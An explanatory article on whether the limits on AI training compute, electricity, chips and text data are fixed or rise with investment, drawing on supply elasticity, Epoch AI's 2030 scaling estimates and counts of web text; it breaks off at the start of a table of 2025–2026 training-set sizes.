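# Are the limits on AI computing power, data and capability fixed, or do they depend on investment?

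## What it means for a limit to be fixed or to depend on price

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take computing power, electricity, data and money to build and run. Developers have made their models more capable in large part by using more of each. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 report by the research organization Epoch AI. To predict how capable AI will be in five or ten years, forecasters therefore often begin by estimating how much of each input developers will be able to get.

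Those estimates rest on different ideas of what a limit is. One forecaster counts the text on the internet, or adds up chipmakers' announced factory plans, and treats the total as a fixed limit. Another assumes that if developers offer more money, suppliers will build more factories and power plants, raising the limit. The difference matters because spending is rising fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of the organization's data, puts the compute and infrastructure spending of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

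### The inputs and their units

To train a model, a computer runs text through it, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The computer repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP to train, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The largest training runs probably passed 1e26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report. Epoch AI considers runs of 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030.

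Specialized chips do this work. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a single one running at full speed would need more than 600 years to complete GPT-4's training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up by converting each into H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's 2024 report used 16-bit operations, so the two sets of totals are not exactly comparable.

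Each AI chip sits beside high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed data to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market for this memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a working unit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. The finished chips also need electricity. An H100 chip, with its share of networking and cooling, draws about 1,700 watts at peak, and the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model needed 27 megawatts.

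Training data and model output consist of tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. A scaling law links data to compute. It is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The scaling law that Epoch AI uses implies that developers should enlarge the model and the dataset in equal proportion. If they use 30 times as much data, the model should also be 30 times as large, and training takes 900 times as much compute because every token has to pass through the whole model. Demand for text therefore grows much more slowly than demand for computing power.

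Much of the money goes into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centers and factories. The physical inputs are of little use without each other. A chip, for example, does nothing without electricity. At any moment, one input runs short first and limits the rest, and economists call it the binding constraint.

### Four things that people call a limit

**Laws of physics** set some limits that no budget can change, but the limits derived from them can also depend a good deal on engineering choices. For example, signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light. If a developer spread one training run over data centers on an 11,000-kilometer loop across the United States, each update of the model would need two trips around the loop. These would take about 110 milliseconds in total, which would allow about 240 million updates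 in a 300-day run. Epoch AI calculates that this would cap the run at about 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the size it considers feasible for 2030. The cap is less fixed than the signal speed because it also depends on how far apart the data centers are and how much text each update can absorb (Epoch AI assumed 60 million tokens).

**A finite stock** is an existing amount that nobody can increase. The clearest example in AI is the text that people had written by the end of last year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They also estimate that text on the part of the web that search engines index grows by between 0 and 10 percent a year, but people mostly write for reasons that have little to do with AI developers' budgets. Money can change how much of the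 stock is usable, for instance when a developer licenses a publisher's archive or transcribes video.

**A rate of production** is the number of chips, or gigawatts of new power stations, produced per year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so a production figure needs a date. A rate is easy to confuse with a stock, which is the total accumulated so far. Broadcom's shipment of 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 is a rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports a stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the time of its release. Spending can raise a rate of production, after a delay, because firms can build more factories.

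**The most anyone will pay** is a limit on demand. A developer that could get ten million chips may still not order them if it doubts that the resulting models will earn the money back. More spending cannot raise this limit, because it is a limit on spending itself. It can change quickly, rising with evidence of returns or falling with doubt. Epoch AI left investment decisions out of its 2024 report, but noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI able to do even a fraction of their work would justify trillions of dollars of investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

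The quantity sold is not enough to tell whether buyers are reluctant or suppliers are constrained, but prices help. If chip sales stall while prices rise, supply is probably the obstacle. If sales and prices both fall, buyers have probably pulled back.

### Supply elasticity

Economists measure the response of supply with the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent:

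e = (percentage change in quantity) / (percentage change in price)

A limit is fixed if the elasticity of supply is zero over the whole forecast period, meaning that buyers get no more by paying more. If the elasticity is above zero, the limit depends on price, and the size of the elasticity matters a great deal.

Forecasters usually have a view on how much buyers will spend and a much weaker one on the price they will face. To get from spending to quantity, suppose that the elasticity is the same at every price. With today's quantity Q₀ and today's price P₀, supply follows

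Q = Q₀ (P/P₀)^e

Spending is price times quantity, so it grows by the factor (P/P₀)^(1+e). If buyers multiply their spending by s, the price must therefore rise by the factor s^(1/(1+e)), and the quantity rises by

Q/Q₀ = s^(e/(1+e))

When buyers spend more, part of the extra money buys more output and the rest goes to higher prices. The table shows this split when spending rises tenfold, and how much buyers would need to spend to get ten times the quantity. The elasticities are illustrative and were not measured for any AI input.

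| Supply elasticity | Price after tenfold spending | Quantity after tenfold spending | Spending needed for tenfold quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | unchanged | no amount is enough |
| 0.2 | 6.8 times | 1.5 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 4 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 18 times |

An elasticity of 0.2 is not zero, but for a buyer who wants ten times as much it might as well be.

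Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use the same curve for compute in a model of how automation affects employment. Their equations imply that a share e/(1+e) of what buyers spend, where e is the elasticity of supply, pays for the real resources used to produce the compute. The rest is surplus for suppliers, who would have delivered most of the output for less. The surplus is five sixths of spending at an elasticity of 0.2 and one fifth at an elasticity of 4. High supplier profits are therefore one sign of inelastic supply, but a weak one, because a single firm sells about 86 percent of AI chips and its profits may reflect near-monopoly pricing.

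Other researchers assume that capacity is fixed. In the model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a company runs a cluster of a given size, and the cost of serving one more token rises without bound as use approaches that size. The congestion part of the cost is ten times its idle level at 90 percent of capacity and a hundred times at 99 percent. Fixed capacity is a sensible assumption for a company setting this month's prices but a poor one for 2030, because the company can buy more chips by then.

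*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) makes a looser version of the claim, that compute and memory "are not infinitely elastic resources". This is surely true, as it is of most manufactured goods. The paper also calls more efficient software and design "the only viable mechanism" for growth when chip supply is finite. That second claim requires the much stronger assumption that the elasticity of supply is close to zero.

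How much supply responds to price also depends on who is buying. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Elasticity of Supply*, supply is more elastic when an industry uses only a small share of the total supply of its inputs, and when the market is local rather than global. Both apply to chips. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that year's H100s to use about 5 percent of the capacity of one of TSMC's advanced production lines, so Nvidia had room to outbid phone makers for the rest. It had less room to do this in advanced packaging, because AI chips already used most of the capacity. A single AI developer can also get more chips by outbidding another, but this doesn't increase the world's total.

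Two complications make the simple formula less reliable. First, technology shifts the whole curve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a forecaster who attributed all growth in capacity to spending would overstate the elasticity. Second, developers care about the total cost of their inputs. Epoch AI expects the power for a 2030 training cluster to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. If the price of power doubled, the combined cost would rise by a little under 30 percent, so developers short of electricity could afford to bid well above its present price.

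### Lead times

An input's elasticity depends on how long suppliers have had to react. Macmillan's *Elasticity of Supply*, another textbook chapter, separates three periods. At first, producers can sell only what they have already made, so higher demand only raises the price. In the short run, firms get more out of their existing plants. In the long run, they build new plants and other firms enter, so the price ends up only slightly higher. Memory makers were at the short-run stage in 2024, when they met much of the demand for high-bandwidth memory by converting capacity from ordinary memory chips.

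How long the sequence takes depends on the lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Lead times can differ widely within one input. According to Epoch AI, a company can build a gas or solar plant in the United States in under two years, and new transformers take up to two years to arrive. New power plants have recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take about ten. Even if a buyer decided today to pay almost any price for grid power, supply would be nearly unchanged after one year, though it could be much larger after ten. The slowest step determines the total delay, unless the buyer finds a way around it, such as putting the power plant next to the data center.

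Because of lead times, this year's supply also depends on how much demand suppliers expected several years ago. If they anticipated the demand, new capacity can arrive without a jump in price. If they underestimated it, even a very high price adds little supply at first, and the limit would look fixed to a forecaster who measured the elasticity that year.

### Reserves and resources

Mineral economists have long dealt with quantities that look fixed and then grow. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) report *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* defines two of their terms, resources and reserves. A resource is a concentration of material in the earth's crust that is feasible to extract now or may be later, including undiscovered deposits. Reserves are the part that companies could extract economically at the time of the estimate. They are like a working inventory that companies develop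 as far as their business requires, and the total depends on drilling costs, taxes, demand and the mineral's price.

Copper reserves have grown despite decades of mining. In 1970 geologists put the world's copper resources at 1.6 billion metric tons and its reserves at about 280 million. Companies have since mined about 712 million tons, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million, more than 3.5 times the 1970 figure. The 1970 estimate of resources was also too low, since the copper mined after 1970 and the 2024 reserves add up to about 1.69 billion tons.

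Many of the quantities in AI forecasts are reserves in this sense. Text that passes today's quality filters, chips in announced factory plans and electricity in utilities' projections are amounts that seemed worth supplying given the prices and techniques of the time. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the entire web, including pages that search engines do not reach, holds 3,100 trillion tokens, a figure closer to a resource. The comparison with copper justifies only limited confidence that AI's reserves will grow. Copper reserves had half a century to grow, while a forecast for 2030 allows a few years. Copper's history is also no evidence that low-quality text will turn out to be worth training on.

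### What to ask of a forecast

To interpret a forecast of AI inputs, a reader needs to know what the forecaster holds constant, what responds to money, and how fast. These details tend to be in the assumptions rather than beside the headline number. For example, Epoch AI reached its figure of 2e29 FLOP by holding the supply of power at the levels that utilities and independent analysts were already forecasting, which it called a conservative choice. Elsewhere in the same report, it judged that suppliers could expand gas or solar power rapidly within three to five years of deciding to do so, if the grid did not hold them up. The estimate therefore describes what developers could do with the power supply already forecast, and a developer willing to pay for new power stations early enough might exceed it.

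## Engineering estimates of the computing power available

An engineering estimate derives the largest possible training run from physical capacity, such as the gigawatts utilities plan to supply or the chips factories plan to make. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used this method to reach its figure of 2e29 FLOP. When the report came out in August 2024, the largest training runs had used about 5e25 FLOP. In the two years since, researchers have revisited several of its inputs.

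To convert chips into training compute, a forecaster multiplies four numbers:

C = n × r × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the utilization (the share of that peak rate achieved in practice), and t is the length of the run in seconds. For example, 16 million H100s, each capable of up to 2e15 8-bit operations per second, complete 2e29 operations in six months at 40 percent utilization. To find n from the available electricity, the forecaster divides the available power by the power each chip draws.

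Epoch AI calculated separately how far electricity, chips, data and latency (the delay in communication between chips) would let training grow. The table gives Epoch's 80 percent ranges for all but data. Epoch judged that power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

| Possible limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) | What Epoch AI took as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | Announced and reported projects |
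| Power over several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | Growth forecasts by utilities and analysts |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | Suppliers' expansion plans and recent growth |
| Latency | does not apply | 3e30 to 1e32 | Delays in existing chips and networks |

### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 GW, roughly 200 times the 27 megawatts that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The run would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's, but three changes would reduce the power required by a factor of 24. Chips had been improving their energy efficiency by 28 percent a year, which would make them four times as efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again. Training runs were also getting longer, and a run that lasts three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment.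 For comparison, all the data centers in the United States were drawing about 20 GW on average at the time, and a large aluminum smelter draws up to about 1 GW.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power available to a single campus on announcements and press reports. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus that might need 5 GW by 2030. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find. The range of 1 to 5 GW therefore describes what companies thought worth attempting in mid-2024, which makes it a reserve in the mineral economists' sense. It leaves out power stations that a developer might build for itself. According to Epoch AI, one station of more than 3 GW in Florida took about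 five years from permit to completion. Even a 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days of training to reach 2e29 FLOP, and in 100 days it would reach about 7e28.

A developer could get more power by spreading a training run over several sites. To estimate how much, Epoch AI began with the total capacity of American data centers, about 40 GW. Forecasts from utilities and analysts suggested growth of around 15 percent a year, which would bring the total to 90 GW by 2030. Web services, ordinary cloud computing and other uses would grow by 8 percent a year and take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might have a third of that and use 80 percent of its share for one training run, or about 8 GW.

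This calculation is sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity, because AI gets only the power that other uses leave. If capacity grew by 10 percent a year instead of 15, it would reach about 71 GW, leaving 11 GW for AI and about 3 GW for the largest run. At 20 percent, the total would be about 119 GW and the largest run could have about 15 GW. The power available to the largest run is thus five times as high at 20 percent growth as at 10 percent, which helps explain why the published range runs from 2 to 45 GW.

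The subtraction also assumes that cloud companies won't give AI any of the power they had meant for other uses, though they seem quite likely to do so if AI is profitable. Epoch AI mentioned this possibility but kept the other uses growing at their forecast rate. It also pointed out that regulators scrutinize the prices American utilities charge, which could limit how far data centers can outbid other customers. Both of its power estimates thus took supply from existing plans and assumed that a developer would pay for its share.

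### Training over several sites

When developers split a training run between data centers, each site processes part of a batch, the group of tokens that the model works through between one update and the next. The sites must then exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. If every parameter takes 8 bits and the network has to carry the gradients around the sites twice, each exchange takes

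t = 16N/F + 2d

seconds, where N is the number of parameters, F is the bandwidth of the links in bits per second, and d is the time a signal needs for a round trip of the network.

Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters and a link served by a single modern switch, which carries 51.2 terabits a second. Each exchange takes about 5 seconds, so a 300-day run allows about 5 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model trains on about 3e14 tokens, which is the right amount of data for its size, and the run uses 3e28 FLOP. The signal delay of 110 milliseconds hardly matters at this scale. As long as that remains true, doubling the bandwidth doubles the largest possible run.

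Developers can buy more bandwidth between data centers. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, from faster switches and from putting 8 to 32 of them on each link, which would support training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. It cited the 6,000-kilometer MAREA cable across the Atlantic, which carries 200 terabits a second and cost $165 million. Twenty such cables would provide 4 petabits a second for $3.3 billion. Prices on land may differ a good deal, but the chips for the same run would cost around $200 billion, so bandwidth is unlikely to stop a developer who can afford the rest. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers, though it is unclear how far apart they were.

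### Chips

A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get about a fifth of the world's production, the world has to make about 100 million of them. In 2024, analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s.

Epoch AI assumed that AI chip production would grow by between 30 and 100 percent a year. TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow by 50 percent a year, which Epoch AI reduced to about 35 percent in volume because it expected TSMC to raise prices. The chip designer AMD forecast 70 percent, or about 60 percent in volume. TSMC also planned to expand its advanced packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected high-bandwidth memory to grow by 45 percent a year. Over six years, 30 percent annual growth multiplies production by about 5 and 100 percent multiplies it by 64, so the range of estimates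 is again very wide. Epoch AI's median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

Unlike a count of text, the chip estimate doesn't treat supply as fixed. Suppliers planned for the orders they expected, so their forecasts already reflect a good deal of future spending by AI developers. Epoch AI left out any response to spending beyond what suppliers expected. If demand exceeded TSMC's forecast, the estimate would be too low, by an amount that depends on how quickly packaging and memory makers could add capacity.

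Epoch AI did estimate in one case how output responds to investment. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital expenditure grew by about 15 percent a year and its output of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, grew by about 8 percent a year. If output is proportional to capital expenditure raised to a constant power, the exponent is about 0.53, so ten times the investment would yield about 3.4 times the wafers. The exponent relates output to the supplier's own investment rather than to price, so it is not a supply elasticity. It suggests that new wafer capacity gets steadily more expensive, although part of the extra spending went into making better wafers, an improvement that counting wafers doesn't measure.

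Wafer supply was not the main constraint. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC devoted all of its advanced production lines to AI chips, and packaging and memory kept up, the largest training run could be about ten times bigger, at 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP. Epoch AI excluded this scenario, in which Nvidia completely outbids phone makers, from its main estimate.

The final simulation accounts for investment indirectly. Epoch AI drew thousands of combinations of growth rates and set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because it reasoned that anyone investing heavily in one would also invest in the other. It gave the length of training runs the same positive correlation with growth in power and chips. Its stated reason was that developers short of power or chips would train for longer, but that implies a negative correlation. With a positive correlation, long runs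 tend to coincide with plentiful supply, which makes the range of outcomes wider than it should be.

### Limits on moving data between chips

Even with all the chips and power it wants, a developer cannot finish an arbitrarily large training run in a given time, because some steps have to wait for others. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and each update needs the result of the previous update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out where these dependencies would stop the growth of training runs.

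In their simplified model, each layer requires two matrix multiplications on the way forward through the network and two on the way back. If a model has L layers and each multiplication takes at least τ seconds, including the time to pass on the result, then one update takes at least 4Lτ. The number of updates is the size of the dataset divided by the batch size b. Under the usual scaling law, a model with N parameters should train on about 20N tokens, so a run that has to finish in time t must satisfy

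4Lτ × 20N/b ≤ t

Training compute is 6 operations per parameter per token, or 120N² in total. The largest possible run is therefore

C = 120 × (bt / 80Lτ)²

This formula does not include the number of chips, so buying more cannot raise the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months of training and a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication. On these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained has about 440 trillion parameters, and training it takes 2e31 FLOP. This "latency wall" is about 200,000 times the 1e26 FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Epoch AI assumed larger batches and longer delays and arrived at a similar range.

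Because the bracket is squared, training for nine months instead of three would raise the limit ninefold. The two researchers think a tenfold cut in the delays may be the most engineers can achieve without a major change in technology. That cut would raise the limit a hundredfold.

The batch size is the hardest input to estimate. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a critical batch size they hardly improve each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this critical size grows slowly, as the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it grows as roughly the cube root. If they are right, training could remain efficient up to about 3e33 FLOP. Buying more chips would not raise this limit, but resolving how the critical batch size grows could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

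Well before reaching the hard limit, chips begin to spend more of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph identified the point where utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. They first simulated H100s in their standard arrangement, where Nvidia's fast NVLink connects chips in groups of eight and a slower network connects the groups. They then simulated better hardware.

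| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with the standard network | 2e28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1e29 |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4e29 |
| Both improvements | 5e31 |

Past this point, more spending still buys more training, but less per dollar. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization falls in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a cluster with ten times as many chips does about five times as much work. Extra chips add nothing only when latency becomes the bottleneck. The decline in efficiency is therefore a price-dependent limit, and the fixed limit set by latency lies some way beyond it.

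The 2e29 FLOP estimate is ten times the size at which H100 clusters become inefficient in the baseline simulation. In a footnote to its 2024 report, Epoch AI left out the loss of utilization from slow memory access, even though it expected that loss to occur before the latency wall on existing hardware. A run of 2e29 FLOP would probably need better networks, longer training or larger batches than the baseline allows. Each of these seems possible by 2030, and NVLink speeds throughout the cluster would be enough on their own. Cost may well limit training runs before physics does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

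### The energy efficiency of silicon

Every estimate that starts from electricity depends on how many operations a chip can perform with each unit of energy, and this number has a ceiling. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it for CMOS, the technology of nearly all present processors. Most of the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. They therefore wrote the energy per operation as

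E = mq + wcℓV²

In the first term, m is the number of transistors that switch and q is the energy each switch takes. In the second, w is the number of wires the chip charges, c is their capacitance per unit of length, ℓ is their average length and V is the voltage. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for q because erasing one bit always releases some heat. Switching reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum. The other quantities depend on engineering. For example, the researchers allowed for 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit operation, since a real chip needs a lot of circuitry besides the multiplier.

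The central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation. At the 28 percent annual improvement that Epoch AI extrapolated, chips would take about 22 years to reach the central estimate. The forecast for 2030 requires only a fourfold improvement in hardware and a doubling from lower precision, so this limit is very unlikely to affect training before then.

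The limit also applies only to CMOS chips. Ho and colleagues assumed that a chip loses nearly all the energy stored in its transistors and wires as heat each time they switch. Reversible designs could in principle recover much of that energy, but they are hard to build. More spending cannot raise the limit for CMOS, though spending on research might produce a technology with a higher limit.

The ceiling on energy efficiency also affects the cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would make up most of the cost of computing, and efficiency would then determine how much a given budget could buy. At the central estimate of the ceiling and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for about 1e22 16-bit operations. Training GPT-4 would then take about $2,000 of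 electricity, ignoring cooling and idle time. That is extremely cheap by present standards, but the cost could not fall further unless electricity became cheaper.

### Later estimates and the sites of 2026

In 2025 Epoch AI examined power again in a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organization for the electricity industry. The paper, *Scaling Intelligence*, forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The power needed for such runs had been growing 2.2-fold a year, and the paper forecasts growth of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Growth could speed up because training runs may stop getting longer. Many already took more than 100 days, and developers who want to adopt new methods quickly have reason not to extend them much further. If training time stops growing, developers must either build larger clusters, which draw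 more power, or accept slower growth in compute.

The range of 4 to 16 GW is a forecast of demand. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether suppliers could meet it, so it cannot confirm the earlier estimate of supply, even though the two overlap. In the same work, Epoch AI used chip production, capital expenditure and outside forecasts to estimate capacity, and found it plausible that AI data centers in the United States would have more than 50 GW by 2030. An estimate made a year earlier, by subtracting other uses from utilities' plans, was 30 GW. The higher figure is still a projection, but the change shows how much an estimate can depend on whose plans the forecaster consults.

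Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019, each on a single campus, and fitted trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they started up. Each year, the number of chips in these systems grew 1.6-fold, their power requirement 2.0-fold and their hardware cost 1.9-fold. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9,000 megawatts.

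They then compared these figures with the likely supply of chips and power. They estimated that two million chips would be 1 to 27 percent of the world's annual production in 2030, so chip supply seemed unlikely to be the limit. They were more concerned about power. A 2 GW system in 2028 looked feasible, but 9 GW in one place would be more than any existing industrial site uses, and they expected developers to spread training over several sites instead. The underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity. The trends for the largest systems are probably more reliable than this low coverage implies, because record-breaking sites are hard to hide, but the dataset includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

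The largest sites have since grown faster than this trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated 600 megawatts for the leading system of June 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site doubles every ten months. The tripling from Colossus to Colossus 2 in about a year and a half fits that rate fairly well.

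At the same pace of growth from 946 megawatts, the largest site would reach about 21 GW by mid-2030, more than twice the figure from Pilz and colleagues and far above the 1 to 5 GW that Epoch AI expected in 2024. This is too simple as a forecast, because the sites that set the trend were small enough to fit into existing power systems. Even if growth slowed to a doubling every 14 months, the largest site would still reach 9 GW by mid-2030. At less than half the recent pace, it would reach 5 GW by the end of 2030. The 2024 range for a single campus now looks low, although no operating site had passed 1 GW by September 2026.

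### Feasible if someone pays

Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run took six months. The three-month run would need the equivalent of 30 million H100s, but by 2030 each new chip should match about nine H100s in performance and cost somewhat more than one. Pilz and colleagues reached the same figure from the trend in hardware costs, and added $90 billion for the data center. The agreement only modestly supports the $200 billion figure, because both calculations extrapolate hardware trends and use some of the same data.

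Pilz and colleagues considered a budget of this size credible. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of spending on AI infrastructure for 2025, Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion, and OpenAI up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project. But these sums cover many sites and several years, and companies can cancel announced projects. Pilz and colleagues wrote that every trend would continue only if AI earned enough to justify the investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes a similar risk from investor sentiment.

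Although the 2024 report left investment decisions aside, Epoch AI suggested that developers might spend the money if, for example, a new model brought in more than $20 billion in its first year. If the largest training run of 2030 uses 2e28 FLOP, that alone will not prove the estimate wrong, since developers may have chosen to buy less than suppliers could offer. A run well above 2e29 FLOP would be clearer evidence of an error, because it would mean that Epoch AI had underestimated either the supply of chips and power or how much training developers could get out of them.

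## Counts of the text available for training, and what more would cost

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from before any AI developer offered to pay for it, so forecasters tend to estimate the supply by counting what exists. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Neither estimate accounts for what developers could get by paying.

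### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from the number of results Google returns. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many pages Google reports for each. If a word appears on 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has 75 billion distinct addresses.

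At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the index contains about 500 trillion tokens. The published figure of 300 trillion effective tokens reflects two adjustments to that total. Much of the web is too low in quality to train on, which lowers the total. Developers can also train on the same text several times with little loss, which raises the effective total by a factor of two to five. Dividing 300 trillion by that factor gives 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, or 12 to 30 percent of the index.

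Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8 percent a year. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since studies of dead links put the loss at 2 to 16 percent a year. Alternatively, Google may limit the index to save money and drop the least useful pages as better ones come along. In that case, the count partly measures what Google finds worth storing.

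### When training sets would reach the stock

To predict when developers would use up the stock, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extends the historical growth of training sets. The other starts from expected training compute and uses the scaling law to work out how much data developers would want. Under that law, a training set of D tokens calls for training compute of

C = 0.3 D²

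Fourfold growth in compute therefore doubles the training set. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock is large enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028. Under this formula, a run of that size needs about 400 trillion tokens, and the stock of 300 trillion would be enough for only 2.7e28 FLOP. But if compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from 2.7e28 to 5e28 FLOP in about five months, so the difference hardly affects the date.

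Such a rough count can give a fairly definite date for when the text will run out because, if training sets double every year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 3.3 years longer.

The date also depends on how large developers make their models. A smaller model costs less to run each time someone uses it, so a developer with many customers may prefer to train a small model on extra data. Researchers call this overtraining. If a developer uses k times as many tokens per parameter as the scaling law recommends, the training set becomes

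D = √(kC/0.3)

For the same compute, overtraining by a factor of 5 multiplies the data by 2.2 and brings the crossing date forward by about a year, to 2027, while a factor of 100 multiplies the data by ten and brings the date forward to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of developers' revenues and costs, and found that a factor as high as 100 could be most profitable. Meta had already overtrained its Llama 3 70B model by a factor of 10.

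### From the 2022 estimate to the 2024 revision

In the first version of their paper, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues separated high-quality text from low-quality text. They predicted that developers would use up the high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and the low-quality text sometime between 2030 and 2050.

They estimated the stock of high-quality text from the makeup of three well-known training sets. About half of the text in those sets was scraped from the web, and much of the rest was books, scientific papers and code. They counted 10 to 30 million digitized books, up to 170 million papers and the public code on GitHub. They assumed that books, papers and code would supply 30 to 50 percent of any high-quality training set, which gave a total of about 9 trillion words. The largest training set at the time had about 2 trillion words.

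This result depended heavily on the assumed mix of training text. Web pages were far more plentiful than books, but the estimate included them only in proportion to the books and papers. In 2023 other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections. According to Villalobos and colleagues, that finding raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and evidence that developers can repeat text raised it by another factor of two to five. The predicted date moved from 2024 to 2028.

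The increase came almost entirely from researchers learning to use more of the existing text, not from new writing, much as better extraction methods turn mineral resources into reserves. Better filtering has less room to raise the estimate again. If 12 to 30 percent of the index is usable now, making every page usable would multiply the stock by three to eight. With demand doubling every year, the larger stock would last two or three years longer.

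### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI finds that training sets for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year, faster than the scaling law requires. The sizes developers have published since early 2025 do not continue this trend. The table combines Epoch AI's data with three technical reports: *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Published | Training set (trillion tokens) |
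|---|---|---|
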